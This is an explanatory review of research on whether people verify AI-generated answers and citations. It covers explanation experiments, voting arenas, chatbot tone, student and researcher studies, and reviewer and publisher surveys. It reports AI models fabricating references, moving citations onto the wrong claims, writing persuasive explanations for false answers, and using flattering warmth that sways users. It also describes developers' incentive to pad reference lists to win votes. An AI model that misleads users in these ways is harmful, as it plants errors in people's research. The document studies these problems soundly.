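Irons and colleagues chart the share of false answers that each group caught but don't print the percentages. Their statistical tests are consistent with the derived percentages. The explanation group did worse than the full-article group by 1.18 standard deviations (a derived gap of 33 percentage points) and worse than the passage group by 1.78 (40 points). The derived percentages are approximate because they assume that exactly 30% of each group's answers were false.

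Overall accuracy hid the problem because people who saw explanations accepted nearly every true answer, which made up for most of the false answers they missed. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a better extraction system. If only 5% of the answers were false and readers caught errors at the same rates, accuracy would be about 95% with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with passages. Explanations would look like the best aid, although people using them would still miss three errors in five.

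People given the passages worked faster than those given the full article, but they rejected about one true answer in six. The formula picked only three paragraphs, and it picked them for similar wording rather than completeness, so they may not have contained everything needed to confirm an answer. A reader who cannot find the evidence may reasonably reject the claim. For someone compiling data, rejecting a true answer mostly means some extra work to look it up again, while a false answer that is accepted may end up in the results.

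The type of answer also mattered. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, such as the main finding, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. Accuracy with passages fell in between and was not significantly lower than with the article. The researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, and it rests on only nine lists and summaries. But claims in a literature summary are usually of this kind, so a few extracted sentences may be a poor substitute for the paper.

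### Why the explanations misled people

The researchers instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was true or false. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was "correct or not". Participants therefore expected an independent check and often got an argument for the answer. When the answer was false, the model sometimes did not follow its instructions and explained why the answer was wrong. Many of the errors that the explanation group caught may have been in those cases.

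The experiment shows that people struggle to catch a false claim when an explanation argues for it and they can't consult the source, as this group couldn't. The same could happen to a reader who asks a chatbot whether its own reference supports its own sentence. The experiment doesn't show that every model explanation is harmful, since a model told to look for mistakes might have helped people find more of them.

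Irons and colleagues describe a similar result from a fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which people accepted false claims more often when a model's explanation supported them. Explanations that argue both for and against a claim have reduced this effect in some experiments but not removed it.

Participants who saw explanations trusted them (5.7 out of seven on average) about as much as other participants trusted the article (5.5) or the passages (5.7). But the explanations raised their trust in the AI that had produced the answers, so asking people whether they trust an explanation might not reveal how it influences them. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so they may also have trusted the AI more because they had found so few mistakes.

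The participants were members of the public reading science news about unfamiliar animals, and they had little reason to care if an error got through. A researcher extracting data for her own review has more to lose from an error and knows what a plausible result looks like. But the participants knew they were looking for errors and had only 15 answers to judge. A researcher checking her 400th answer of the week, after finding the last 50 correct, may be less alert.

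### Which answers win votes

Voting sites gather far more judgements than these experiments, and the voters ask their own questions. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed one such site, open to the public, in *Search Arena*. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models that had searched the web, and could vote for the better answer. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks in the spring of 2025.

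Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers who took part in its first phase each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site has collected more than 20,000 votes.

Both teams used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of competitors from their wins and losses. They added features of the answers, such as the number of citations. A positive coefficient means that, between two equally strong models, the answer with more of that feature tends to win:

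| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations increased an answer's votes almost as much as supporting ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. On SciArena, answers lost votes when their citations were irrelevant or contradicted the claim.

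Zhao and colleagues compare the two coefficients for citation count and conclude that researchers are much less swayed by it. This comparison is valid only if both teams measured the count on the same scale. Miroyan and colleagues used normalised differences between the two answers. Zhao and colleagues describe putting counts of supporting and unsupporting citations into their model, and don't mention a conversion there. If their coefficient of 0.039 is the effect of one extra citation, ten extra citations would give an answer about a 60% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, which would be a considerable effect. If it is the effect of one normalised unit, as 0.209 is, a one-unit advantage would give a 51% chance, compared with 55% in Search Arena.

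The opposite results for irrelevant citations are better evidence of a real difference, because the scale cannot turn a positive coefficient into a negative one. But the two platforms differed in more than their voters. On SciArena, both models received the same 30 extracts from scientific papers, and software removed most differences in formatting. In Search Arena, each system ran its own web search, so the answers could differ more in other ways that voters might have noticed.

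The voting data also can't show that researchers opened the cited papers. A model that cites irrelevant papers may also misuse technical terms or avoid the question, and a specialist would notice those faults without checking the citations. The Search Arena results don't prove that the public likes irrelevant citations for their own sake, because an answer with many of them may cover more ground. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational". In both studies, a language model classified citations by relevance, covering 3,000 votes in SciArena but only about 800 conversations in Search Arena.

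Researchers' votes were probably more dependable. When a second expert judged the same pair of SciArena answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Experts who reviewed a sample of Search Arena votes agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted. Random voting usually pulls coefficients towards zero, so it would not explain why citations mattered more to the public.

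The public also voted for answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media slightly more often than their citation count would predict, and for answers that cited Wikipedia slightly less often. After looking at some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question. By contrast, in a trial by Zhao and colleagues, four researchers who compared SciArena with commercial tools complained that some of the commercial tools cited blogs and media articles.

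### When researchers do count citations

*OmniScientist* (2025) describes another voting platform, ScienceArena, which is separate from SciArena. Those invited to vote on the work of AI research systems included doctoral students and faculty members. In the literature-review category, answers with more citations consistently did better, even if they discussed each work only briefly. Answers that cited fewer works but interpreted them more deeply often lost.

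The strongest claim in *OmniScientist* is that the number of citations has "an almost decisive effect on voting", but the paper gives a single example, in which the losing review had only five citations. The analysis reports no coefficient or number of votes for this category, so it is much weaker evidence than the other two. It also didn't test whether the citations supported the text.

Still, the results can be reconciled. A literature review is supposed to cover a field, and one with five references almost certainly leaves out important work, so a voter has good reason to prefer the longer list. Most SciArena questions were requests for something else, such as an explanation of a concept or an account of current challenges, and fewer than 5% were requests to find papers. Both SciArena models also worked from the same extracts, so one answer could seldom have many more sources than the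 other. Whole research systems that run their own searches can differ far more in how many sources they cite.

The number of citations stops being a sensible cue when systems can add citations without adding coverage. Developers who train systems to win votes that favor longer reference lists would have a reason to add works whether or not they are useful. *OmniScientist* warns developers of this bias and recommends that they improve how systems use references as well as how many they cite.

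In these votes, people chose which of two answers they preferred, which they could do without believing all of it. They also saw the two reference lists side by side, which made a difference in length easy to notice. Readers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues couldn't make that comparison, and five citations had no more effect on them than one.

### Hedging and conflicting sources

Citations and explanations may make people too trusting, and a visible sign of doubt might correct this. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having an AI system answer medical questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to Irons and colleagues, the phrases lowered people's trust in the AI and made their own answers more accurate.

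The benefit had limits. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that participants with access to the AI looked things up elsewhere less often and gave less accurate answers than people without it. Hedging also has to match how reliable each answer is, as it did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Hedging every answer doesn't help readers choose which ones to check.

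Conflict between sources is another possible warning. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, with working links to its sources, and half of the answers each person saw were correct. Participants could search the web or ask other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned a small bonus for each question.

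When participants explained how they had decided whom to believe, they most often cited agreement between sources. Yet participants who visited more ordinary web pages did not give more accurate answers, even when the chatbot was wrong. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because the researchers picked ones on which online sources conflict, and a reader who notices a conflict still has to work out which source is right. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. An earlier study had found this in bottlenose dolphins, but the elephant study became more famous, so a reader could find several pages that repeated the mistake.

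People who used other AI tools a lot gave more accurate answers than people who didn't, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other tools as a way to guard against errors. Their own analysis gives little support to that advice, because the same person was no more accurate on the questions for which they used other tools more. The people who consult several tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

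Participants almost never used the chatbot's own references to check its answers. The links it supplied made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. A search button beside the chatbot opened results for the question in one click, so searching was about as easy as following a link. Following a link can show whether the page supports the answer, but searching may have been the better choice because it is more likely to turn up a page that contradicts the answer.

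These 199 people checked much more than those in the experiment by Ding and colleagues: 82 visited ordinary web pages for every question, and 63 never did. They had a bonus to earn, a search button and hard questions, and they had agreed to install tracking software, so their rate of checking is weak evidence of how often people check in everyday use. The particular question explained hardly any of the split between people who always checked and people who never did. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less, which helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

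### A friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants used a neutral version, and the other half received the same facts and links with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. The warm version did not change how often people checked its answers, but they were more likely to choose its answer when it was wrong (coefficient 0.72, *p* = 0.030). For someone otherwise equally likely to follow or reject the wrong answer, that would raise the chance of following it from 50% to about 67%.

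The researchers conclude that warmth leads people to agree with wrong answers in particular, but the figures fit a simpler explanation, that warmth may make people a little more likely to agree with any answer. When the chatbot was right, the coefficient was 0.66, almost the same size as when it was wrong, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Even a general effect is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together.

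Warmth also did not significantly lower accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This could happen because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Warmth may partly have moved people from one wrong answer to another. A generated summary often doesn't list alternatives, and readers who are persuaded to drop their doubts keep the false claim.

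Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot. If the effect is real, most people did not notice it or did not think it worth mentioning. The experiment also compared a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one, since people rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of seven and the friendly one's at 5.66.

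## Observation of students and researchers at work

When nobody tells students to check a chatbot's references, most don't open them. Users of one AI research tool also rarely opened the papers it cited. Researchers who write literature reviews with AI describe checking at every stage, but this evidence comes from interviews with eight people. Knowing the subject probably helps readers spot errors, but it can also make them accept familiar-sounding answers too quickly.

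### Students judging chatbot answers

Ouyang and Narechania scored the references of nine chat systems and also observed 12 undergraduates using the systems. The students asked each system a set of questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged the accuracy of the answers. The researchers gave no instructions about references and recorded how often students moved the mouse over a reference or clicked on it.

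The rates at which students hovered over and clicked on sources both stayed below 25% on every system. Both were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Yet students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources.

These students had more reason to open a source than most chatbot users, because judging accuracy was their task. How little they checked depends on what the percentages count, which the paper leaves unclear. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students clicked on 12% of all references, they opened

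0.12 × 9.5 = 1.1

references per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they opened nothing for about seven answers in eight.

Ouyang and Narechania see high satisfaction combined with little checking as a possible "trust gap". But chatbots can usually explain things like why leaves change colour, so the students may have been satisfied because the answers were right. The paper does not report how often the students' verdicts were correct, so its results don't show whether they relied too much on the chatbot or sensibly saved time. The students also lost nothing if they missed an error.

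Mouse movements are an imperfect measure of attention too. Eight of the nine systems showed web links, and a student can learn something about a source by reading the website's name beside a sentence, without touching the mouse. Two systems showed no preview on hovering, so students had little reason to hover there.

### What eye-tracking adds

Eye-tracking can record attention that mouse tracking misses, but it has so far revealed little about references. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (2026), Allawati, McKay and colleagues had 36 adults do ten everyday searches, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. Each results page imitated Google's, with an AI-written overview above the ordinary results. Participants looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds on average and at the ordinary results for 14.8 seconds, even though the ordinary results had 2.8 times as many words.

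The researchers had removed the source links from the overviews because of problems with the eye-tracking equipment, so they could not measure attention to references. Four participants gave the missing sources as a reason to distrust the overviews. Some readers evidently notice missing references, whether or not they would have opened them.

People who look at a text for longer don't necessarily believe it more. Of the 33 participants who answered written questions about trust, 15 trusted the ordinary results more and 12 trusted the overviews more. Eight mentioned a need to check the overviews.

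The position of a reference probably affects whether anyone sees it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people paid the most attention to the early part of chatbot answers, and that page layout changed where they looked. A list of references at the end of a long answer may therefore get less attention than links beside the claims.

### Students researching an essay

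A longer task gives students more reason to open sources. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) gave 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin up to 25 minutes to research how AI is affecting education. The students used Perplexity, a search tool that writes answers with links to sources, and took notes for an imaginary essay. Their instructions included gathering evidence from reliable sources. Afterwards, the researchers replayed each student's screen recording and asked the student to explain what they had done, a method called retrospective think-aloud.

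Half of the students received reminders to reflect as they worked. The other 20 asked an average of 4.25 questions and opened an average of 2.75 sources. Twelve of them used a source to find more detail, test an idea or check an answer. If the other eight opened none, those 12 opened about 4.6 each, so the group may have been split between students who read sources and students who don't. Six of the 20 stopped within ten minutes, and four of those six had asked only the essay question.

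The students' explanations show why some of them stopped so early. One accepted Perplexity's answers because they matched what the student already believed. Another, who had received reminders, left a source unopened because the answer was so general that "it looked more truthful than misinformation". Vague statements are indeed harder to get wrong, but they are also less useful as evidence in an essay.

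One of the reminders asked students whether they had fully understood the answer and suggested exploring its sources or asking another question. Students who received reminders opened an average of 3.75 sources, but the difference from the other group could easily be due to chance. The reminders had a clearer effect on how widely students searched. Those who received them covered an average of 4.9 topics, compared with 2.6 in the other group.

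The students were also writing an essay that nobody would grade, and the rules of the experiment barred them from searching any website other than Perplexity. A student who would normally have looked for a paper in a library database could only check it by following Perplexity's links.

### When checking is the assignment

Classroom exercises show how well students check references when they have to. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes an assignment in two chemistry courses. Students wrote essays with ChatGPT, Claude or the university's chatbot, and had to check every reference the chatbot supplied. A librarian first warned them about invented references and taught them to compare details across databases. Students also presented their work in progress to classmates and submitted the AI-assisted drafts.

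The chatbots supplied 456 references, and 47% had at least one fabricated element, typically the year, issue or volume. Students often spent more than an hour checking references and combining the chatbot's text with their own. One student found that none of the cited papers existed and had to start the search again. Despite this work, 49% of the final essays contained fabricated references.

That result sounds like widespread failure, but it has two complications. The library's account uses "fabricated" for wrong details as well as for papers that don't exist, so some of the remaining references may have been real papers with the wrong volume number. The figure also counts essays, not references. Suppose a draft has five bad references and the student has an 87% chance of fixing each one. The chance of fixing all five is

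0.87⁵ = 0.50,

so half of such essays would still contain a bad reference, even though the students had fixed nearly nine in ten. The same result would appear if half the class fixed everything and the other half did nothing. The library's account suggests time pressure, overconfidence and disengagement as possible causes, but the published figures can't show which mattered most.

Other exercises have been easier. In *Retracting ChatGPT*, 66 students judged whether references generated by ChatGPT were complete. This skill is useful, but it can miss fabricated references, which may also be complete.

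Requiring students to check AI output may build a habit of checking. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), students whose course had this requirement described developing routines for verification, and one reported double-checking more. However, some students without the requirement also said they became more sceptical through experience and feedback. These are all self-reports, and they don't show whether the habit lasted after the course.

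A single exercise can also change students' opinions of ChatGPT without making them better at judging its references. *Fact checking ChatGPT* (2023) reports that after one instructor had a class trace ChatGPT's references in 2023, many students wrote that they no longer trusted it as a source of information. If they now reject all its references, they have only gone from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

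### What users of a research tool click on

Usage records from a working product cover far more people than a laboratory study can, and those people have chosen their own questions. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant, which is the same general kind of tool as Elicit. The queries date from February to August 2025 and came from users who had agreed to share their data.

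Asta had two parts. PaperFinder returned a ranked list of papers, and ScholarQA wrote a report with citations. Clicking a citation opened a card with supporting extracts from the paper and a link to the paper's page on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

Users followed at least one link from 5.5% of the reports that a language model had rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it had rated as low quality. They followed links from at least 15% of PaperFinder's lists. The higher rate for lists is unsurprising, because people use a list to find papers and a report to avoid reading them all.

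The figures for reports probably understate how much users checked. A user could compare a claim with the extract on the card without following the link, or could already know the paper. Reports also appeared as collapsed sections with one-sentence summaries. Users could not click on citations in sections they never opened, and they skipped the introduction 43% of the time.

Clicks on citations to see the extracts rose by 27% between Asta users' first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues conclude that people learn with experience that they can verify claims this way. If the figure for first queries includes people who soon gave up on Asta, some of the increase could instead be because those who stayed were more interested in the evidence from the start.

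Clicks are also hard to interpret, because someone who opens a paper may be testing a claim or may want to read more, and the records don't show which. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, checking was associated with lower trust. But Asta's users followed more links from better reports, and those who followed links were more likely to return, so Haddad and colleagues treat these clicks as a sign of satisfaction.

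Some users gave Asta a statement and asked it to find a source. One asked for the source of a sentence about malnutrition that already had the citation "WHO, 2023". Requests for citations or evidence made up 6.3% of users' first queries and 9.7% of queries after their tenth. Users making these requests may have been carefully checking an existing reference, or looking for any paper that agreed with a finished sentence.

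Members of the public are also reluctant to follow links in AI-written answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* reports a study in which people clicked links in Google's overviews 7.4% of the time on desktop computers and 19% on phones. These rates are not directly comparable with Asta's because the two products present their sources differently.

### How researchers check a literature review

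For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight researchers who use AI in their writing: four in computer science, two in biology, one in English and one in political science. Each described or demonstrated their usual way of working in a video call of about 40 minutes. From these accounts, the team put together a typical workflow:

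1. The researcher writes a request or supplies a few known papers, and the model suggests others. The researcher then confirms that the suggestions are real and fit the topic. A biologist does this by copying each title from ChatGPT into Google Scholar or Google.
2. The model summarises the chosen papers or lists their main points. The researcher compares the result with the original papers, looking for errors and for interpretations that the authors never gave.
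3. The model drafts or polishes the text. The researcher reads it again to make sure that the meaning has survived and that each citation is still attached to the right claim.

The researcher may go through these steps several times before the review is finished.

The third check is necessary because rewriting can undo the second. Suppose a researcher confirms that one paper links naps to better mood and another links them to vocabulary. The model then merges the two sentences for smoother reading and puts both citations after the claim about vocabulary. Both papers are real and the researcher has read them, but the paper on mood doesn't support the claim it now follows. Participants reported that rewriting moved citations in this way and blurred technical distinctions.

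Checking can use up the time that AI saves, because each new version needs another comparison with the sources and the tools keep no lasting record of which claims the researcher has already confirmed. One participant starts separate chats so that old paragraphs don't influence new ones, but this scatters the work further. The biologist who searches for titles said that a reliable summary of two or three sentences per paper would save real time, and added, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

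Nogueira and colleagues did not time anyone, so the interviews can't show whether checking takes up all the time that using a model saves. That probably depends on the task. A researcher who asks a model to correct the grammar of her own paragraph knows what the paragraph should mean and can quickly see whether the meaning has changed. Checking a summary of an unfamiliar paper may take almost as long as reading the paper, which leaves little reason to generate the summary.

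Some tools make particular checks easier. Participants preferred SciSpace and Google's NotebookLM when a summary had to stay close to particular papers, and one participant valued NotebookLM's links to the exact place in the paper. Participants used Google Scholar, Scite and LitMaps, which maps related papers, to check what general chatbots had told them.

Nogueira and colleagues describe researchers as relying on a "diverse ecosystem" of tools, but their list of participants shows narrower use. Four of the eight had used no AI tool except ChatGPT, and two others had used ChatGPT and one other general chatbot. Only the two biologists had used any of the specialist tools listed.

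The eight interviewees may also check more than most researchers do. They knew that the interview was about AI in research, and they were asked directly whether they verified its output. By contrast, in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI admitted citing papers it had suggested without reading them.

### Novices and experts

A reader who knows a subject can notice that a claim is implausible, while a newcomer must rely mostly on the prose and how the references look. None of these observational studies tested this difference by giving students and researchers the same faulty summary. The two groups had different tasks, tools and reasons to care, so expertise may not explain differences in how much they checked.

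Some of the evidence fits the idea that people spot errors more easily in subjects they know. The political scientist interviewed by Nogueira and colleagues complained of models creating journals "out of thin air". Someone who knows the journals in a field may notice an invented one at once, but a first-year student would have to look it up. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, most respondents had encountered false output from a language model, and 58% of those had recognised it mainly by its poor content. One wrote that they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. But people can report only the errors they noticed, so we can't tell from these answers how many they missed.

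A reader without subject knowledge may check an answer and still be unable to judge it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verification, but they reported less improvement in evaluating an output's accuracy. One student looked up data and citations in authoritative sources but had little confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

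How much subject knowledge matters also depends on what is being checked. Anyone can search for a title, and the chemistry students had learned how, so the bad references left in their essays probably resulted more from a lack of effort than from a lack of chemistry knowledge. Deciding whether a paper supports a claim depends much more on knowing the subject.

A class exercise at Oregon State University suggests a way to separate the effect of knowledge from that of experience. *PedAIgogy Post #2* describes how students who had researched a topic in depth had ChatGPT write an encyclopedia article about it, with references, and then read the result. The students were undergraduates, but they knew the literature on that topic. Comparing them with classmates who had researched something else would show how much that preparation helps.

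Some familiarity with a topic can also make readers less careful. About two thirds of the students Singh and colleagues observed were moderately familiar with the topic, and some stopped searching because of that familiarity. One student asked a single question and found the answer sufficient, partly because they used AI often and so felt well informed about its effects on education, although frequent use does not necessarily mean knowing the research.

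Experts also use surface cues. Participants told Nogueira and colleagues that an author's reputation and a prestigious journal gave them a much better sense of whether a paper was relevant. These cues save time when the reference is real, but in a fabricated one they could mislead an expert more than a novice, because the expert is more likely to recognise the names.

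## Surveys of researchers, reviewers and students

In surveys, most researchers say they distrust AI output and check it. Peer reviewers say they take most references on trust and look closely at only a few. Worry about errors has grown along with the use of AI. People probably check less than they report in these surveys.

### What authors say they do

For the survey in the GhostCite paper, Xu and colleagues advertised on social media and emailed 300 people picked at random from conference committees and author lists. Of the 97 people who responded, they excluded three who said both that they often pasted in references unchecked and that they verified every detail. Undergraduates and master's students made up 32 of the remaining 94, and 14 of the 94 had never published a peer-reviewed paper. Not everyone answered every question, so the totals differ:

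| What respondents reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Had pasted in a bibliographic entry from the internet without checking it | 39 of 94 |
| Had cited a paper suggested by AI without reading its full text | 13 of 75 |
| Encounter fabricated references often or very often when asking AI for sources | 31 of 75 |
| Always look up an AI-supplied reference, even if it looks perfect | 65 of 75 |
| Check the references carefully when reviewing a paper | 7 of 30 |

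Of the 39 people who pasted in unchecked entries, 26 did so rarely and 13 often. The question wasn't about AI. When asked where they usually get the details of a reference, 61 of 84 people named Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which can give wrong details but draws on an index of existing records.

The 13 people who cited AI-suggested papers without reading the full text may have read the abstracts, because they were asked only about the full text. Citing papers without reading them in full is also common without AI. Of 84 respondents, 38 would cite a paper based on its abstract or title if they couldn't get the full text. Only 13 of 94 agreed that it was acceptable to cite a paper from an AI summary without reading the original, while 64 disagreed and 17 were neutral.

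Of the 50 respondents who ask chatbots for references, 31 (62%) often encounter fabricated ones. The share of all 75 respondents is lower (41%) because the other 25 never ask a chatbot for references. When a reference has a broken link, 45 of the 75 assume that the paper exists and search for it, while 24 discard the reference as a fabrication. Searching is the better response because Topaz and colleagues found that models often attach wrong identifiers to real papers. Two people said they would keep the reference and delete the identifier, which might prevent the next reader from noticing a problem.

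Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence, because 65 of 75 claimed always to check AI references but 39 of 94 admitted pasting in entries unchecked. They may be right, but both answers could be true, since someone can check every reference a chatbot supplies and still have once copied an entry from Google Scholar without reading it. Xu and colleagues also state in their discussion that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations significantly more often than those who didn't, but none of the 40 survey questions could have measured that.

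### Which citations reviewers check

Among the 30 reviewers in the same survey, 18 skimmed the references and five did not look at them, so 23 did not check them thoroughly. Allowing only for chance in such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Twenty-eight reviewers looked for important work that the authors had left out, but only 10 looked for papers that might not exist.

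*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers in AI and human-computer interaction check citations. The researchers began by reading the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading venues: CHI, CSCW, AAAI, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Five ask reviewers to judge how a paper fits into earlier research. Only ICLR encourages them to look up cited work, and it doesn't say how many citations to check. ICLR and ICML advise some tolerance of missing citations. None of the six explains how to check whether a citation supports its sentence or what to do if it doesn't.

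Fang and colleagues then interviewed 12 reviewers, seven of them doctoral students, whom they found through their own contacts and further recommendations. These reviewers checked the citations that a paper's argument depended on, such as those that defined the research problem, identified a gap in the literature or compared the results with the best existing method. One estimated that only three to five papers in a list of a hundred really matter. The reviewers tended to skip background citations, especially when the surrounding text seemed reasonable or matched what they already knew.

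Reviewers checked so little partly because they lacked time. They also regarded accurate citation as the author's job, and one opened cited papers mainly to learn something, not to catch mistakes. Another said that 90% of citations can't be verified by someone who doesn't know the field well. A reviewer working outside her specialty may therefore not question a citation she doubts.

When time is short, reviewers can sensibly check only the citations that matter most to the argument, but plausible background claims then go unchecked. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. It has been cited more than 1,700 times, often to support the claim that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. A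 reviewer could easily confirm that the letter exists and that its details are correct, but would have had to read it to see the problem.

The reviewers trusted citations by default because they saw honest citation as an implicit agreement among all researchers, but finding one mistake could change their view of the whole paper. News of AI-generated references had made several reviewers more wary, and one mentioned problems at that year's ICLR conference. Another had noticed authors citing weaker papers when better or more recent ones made the same point.

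### What 203 reviewers reported

Fang and colleagues next surveyed people who had published at CHI or AAAI in 2026 and had reviewing experience. They received 203 valid responses, 119 from CHI authors and 84 from AAAI authors. For each of seven types of citation, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important it was, how thoroughly they checked unfamiliar works and how much effort they put in.

The researchers' statistical model compared each type with background citations. For citations to a method, the coefficient for how widely reviewers checked was 1.27. Since *e*^1.27 is about 3.6, the odds of giving a higher rating were about 3.6 times as great as for background citations. The other coefficients convert in the same way:

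| Type of citation | Importance | How widely checked | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method the authors used | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Results used for comparison | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Other relevant work | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Theory or equation the authors used | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Work the authors criticised or rejected | 1.3* | 1.3* | 1.7 |
| Other data or information | 1.6 | 0.9* | 1.3* |

\* Not significantly different from background citations.

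Reviewers considered citations for other data or information somewhat more important than background citations, but they did not report checking them more. These are citations for facts and figures taken from another paper for purposes other than comparison. Generated summaries contain many such facts, and readers usually have to open the source to check them.

Reviewers who trusted citations more also reported checking them more widely. Each extra point of trust on the five-point scale was associated with 43% higher odds of a higher checking rating. This is the opposite of what Baier's idea of trust as not monitoring would predict. One possible reason is that the trust question was about a paper the person had recently reviewed, so someone who had checked its citations and found them sound would score high on both. Another is that some people choose high numbers on every scale.

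Fang and colleagues worry that if fabricated references make reviewers trust citations less, reviewers will put less effort into checking them. Their survey gives little support for this. The association between trust and effort was not statistically significant, although they treat it as real in their discussion, and a single survey cannot show which came first. In the interviews, reviewers who had heard about AI-generated references had become more attentive to citation problems.

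Respondents who knew the guidelines also checked more references, but the guidelines may not be the cause. Of the 188 respondents who consulted them, 95 had seen nothing in them about verifying citations, 79 had seen a brief mention and 14 had seen detailed instructions. Guidelines that barely mention citations seem unlikely to make people check them. Conscientious reviewers probably both read the guidelines and check more references. Years of reviewing experience made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

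Of the 203 reviewers, 178 said lack of time made checking difficult, 128 chose the difficulty of finding the relevant statement in the source, 88 chose unfamiliarity with the subject, and 82 chose restricted access to papers. In an open question about tools, 72 people asked for help finding the exact passage, but only 15 wanted a tool to check that the cited work exists. Software that looks up titles would therefore not solve most of these reviewers' difficulties.

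Of 203 respondents, 159 would accept some help from generative AI with checking whether citations support claims. Fewer than 10% would hand the task over completely for any type of citation. They were more willing to delegate the checking of background citations than of citations to methods, theories or criticised work, so AI might check the citations that humans are least likely to look at again.

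### Worry has grown along with use

Publishers have run much larger surveys, and some have repeated their questions. Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and summarised the results in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*. *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025) describes the earlier round, which included a spring 2024 survey with 1,043 responses. *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) covers more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries. Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers for Heaton (2026), *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*. Its previous survey had 2,345 respondents, according to Library Learning Space (2024).

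| Publisher | Use of AI in 2024 | Latest figure | Doubts in the latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley | 57% used AI tools | 84% (2025) | 64% worried about inaccuracy and fabrication, up from 51% |
| Elsevier | 37% used AI in their work | 58% (2025) | 39% called AI tools unreliable, 22% trustworthy |
| Oxford University Press | 43% used chatbots | 68% (2026) | 20% trusted AI-generated outputs |

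Wiley's figures show most clearly that use and worry have risen together. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 8% must have both used AI and worried about errors in 2024, because 57% and 51% add up to 108%. By 2025 that minimum was 48%, so many people use AI despite worrying about errors.

Wiley may be right to attribute the extra worry to experience. But the surveys did not follow the same people, so cautious researchers who avoided AI in 2024 may instead have started using it by 2025. News reports about fabricated references could also have raised concern among people who had never found one themselves.

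In the survey by Oxford University Press, only 26% of researchers found AI-generated literature summaries accurate, while 46% used AI to summarise existing research. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least one in five used AI summaries without considering them accurate. That can be reasonable for someone who uses a summary only to decide which papers to read.

People can also be satisfied with AI tools without trusting them. *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026) describes a survey by Springer Nature and two Chinese institutions that received more than 10,400 responses. Nearly two thirds of respondents were satisfied with AI for finding content, but respondents still worried about the accuracy and reliability of what it recommended.

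Researchers' views of AI differ widely between countries. In Elsevier's survey, 60% of researchers in China thought AI could improve the quality of their work, compared with 22% in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom, so a worldwide average depends partly on how many people from each country answered. Views also differ within countries. *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (Ithaka S+R, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 4,003 American researchers, who were deeply divided over AI but widely shared the principle of disclosure.

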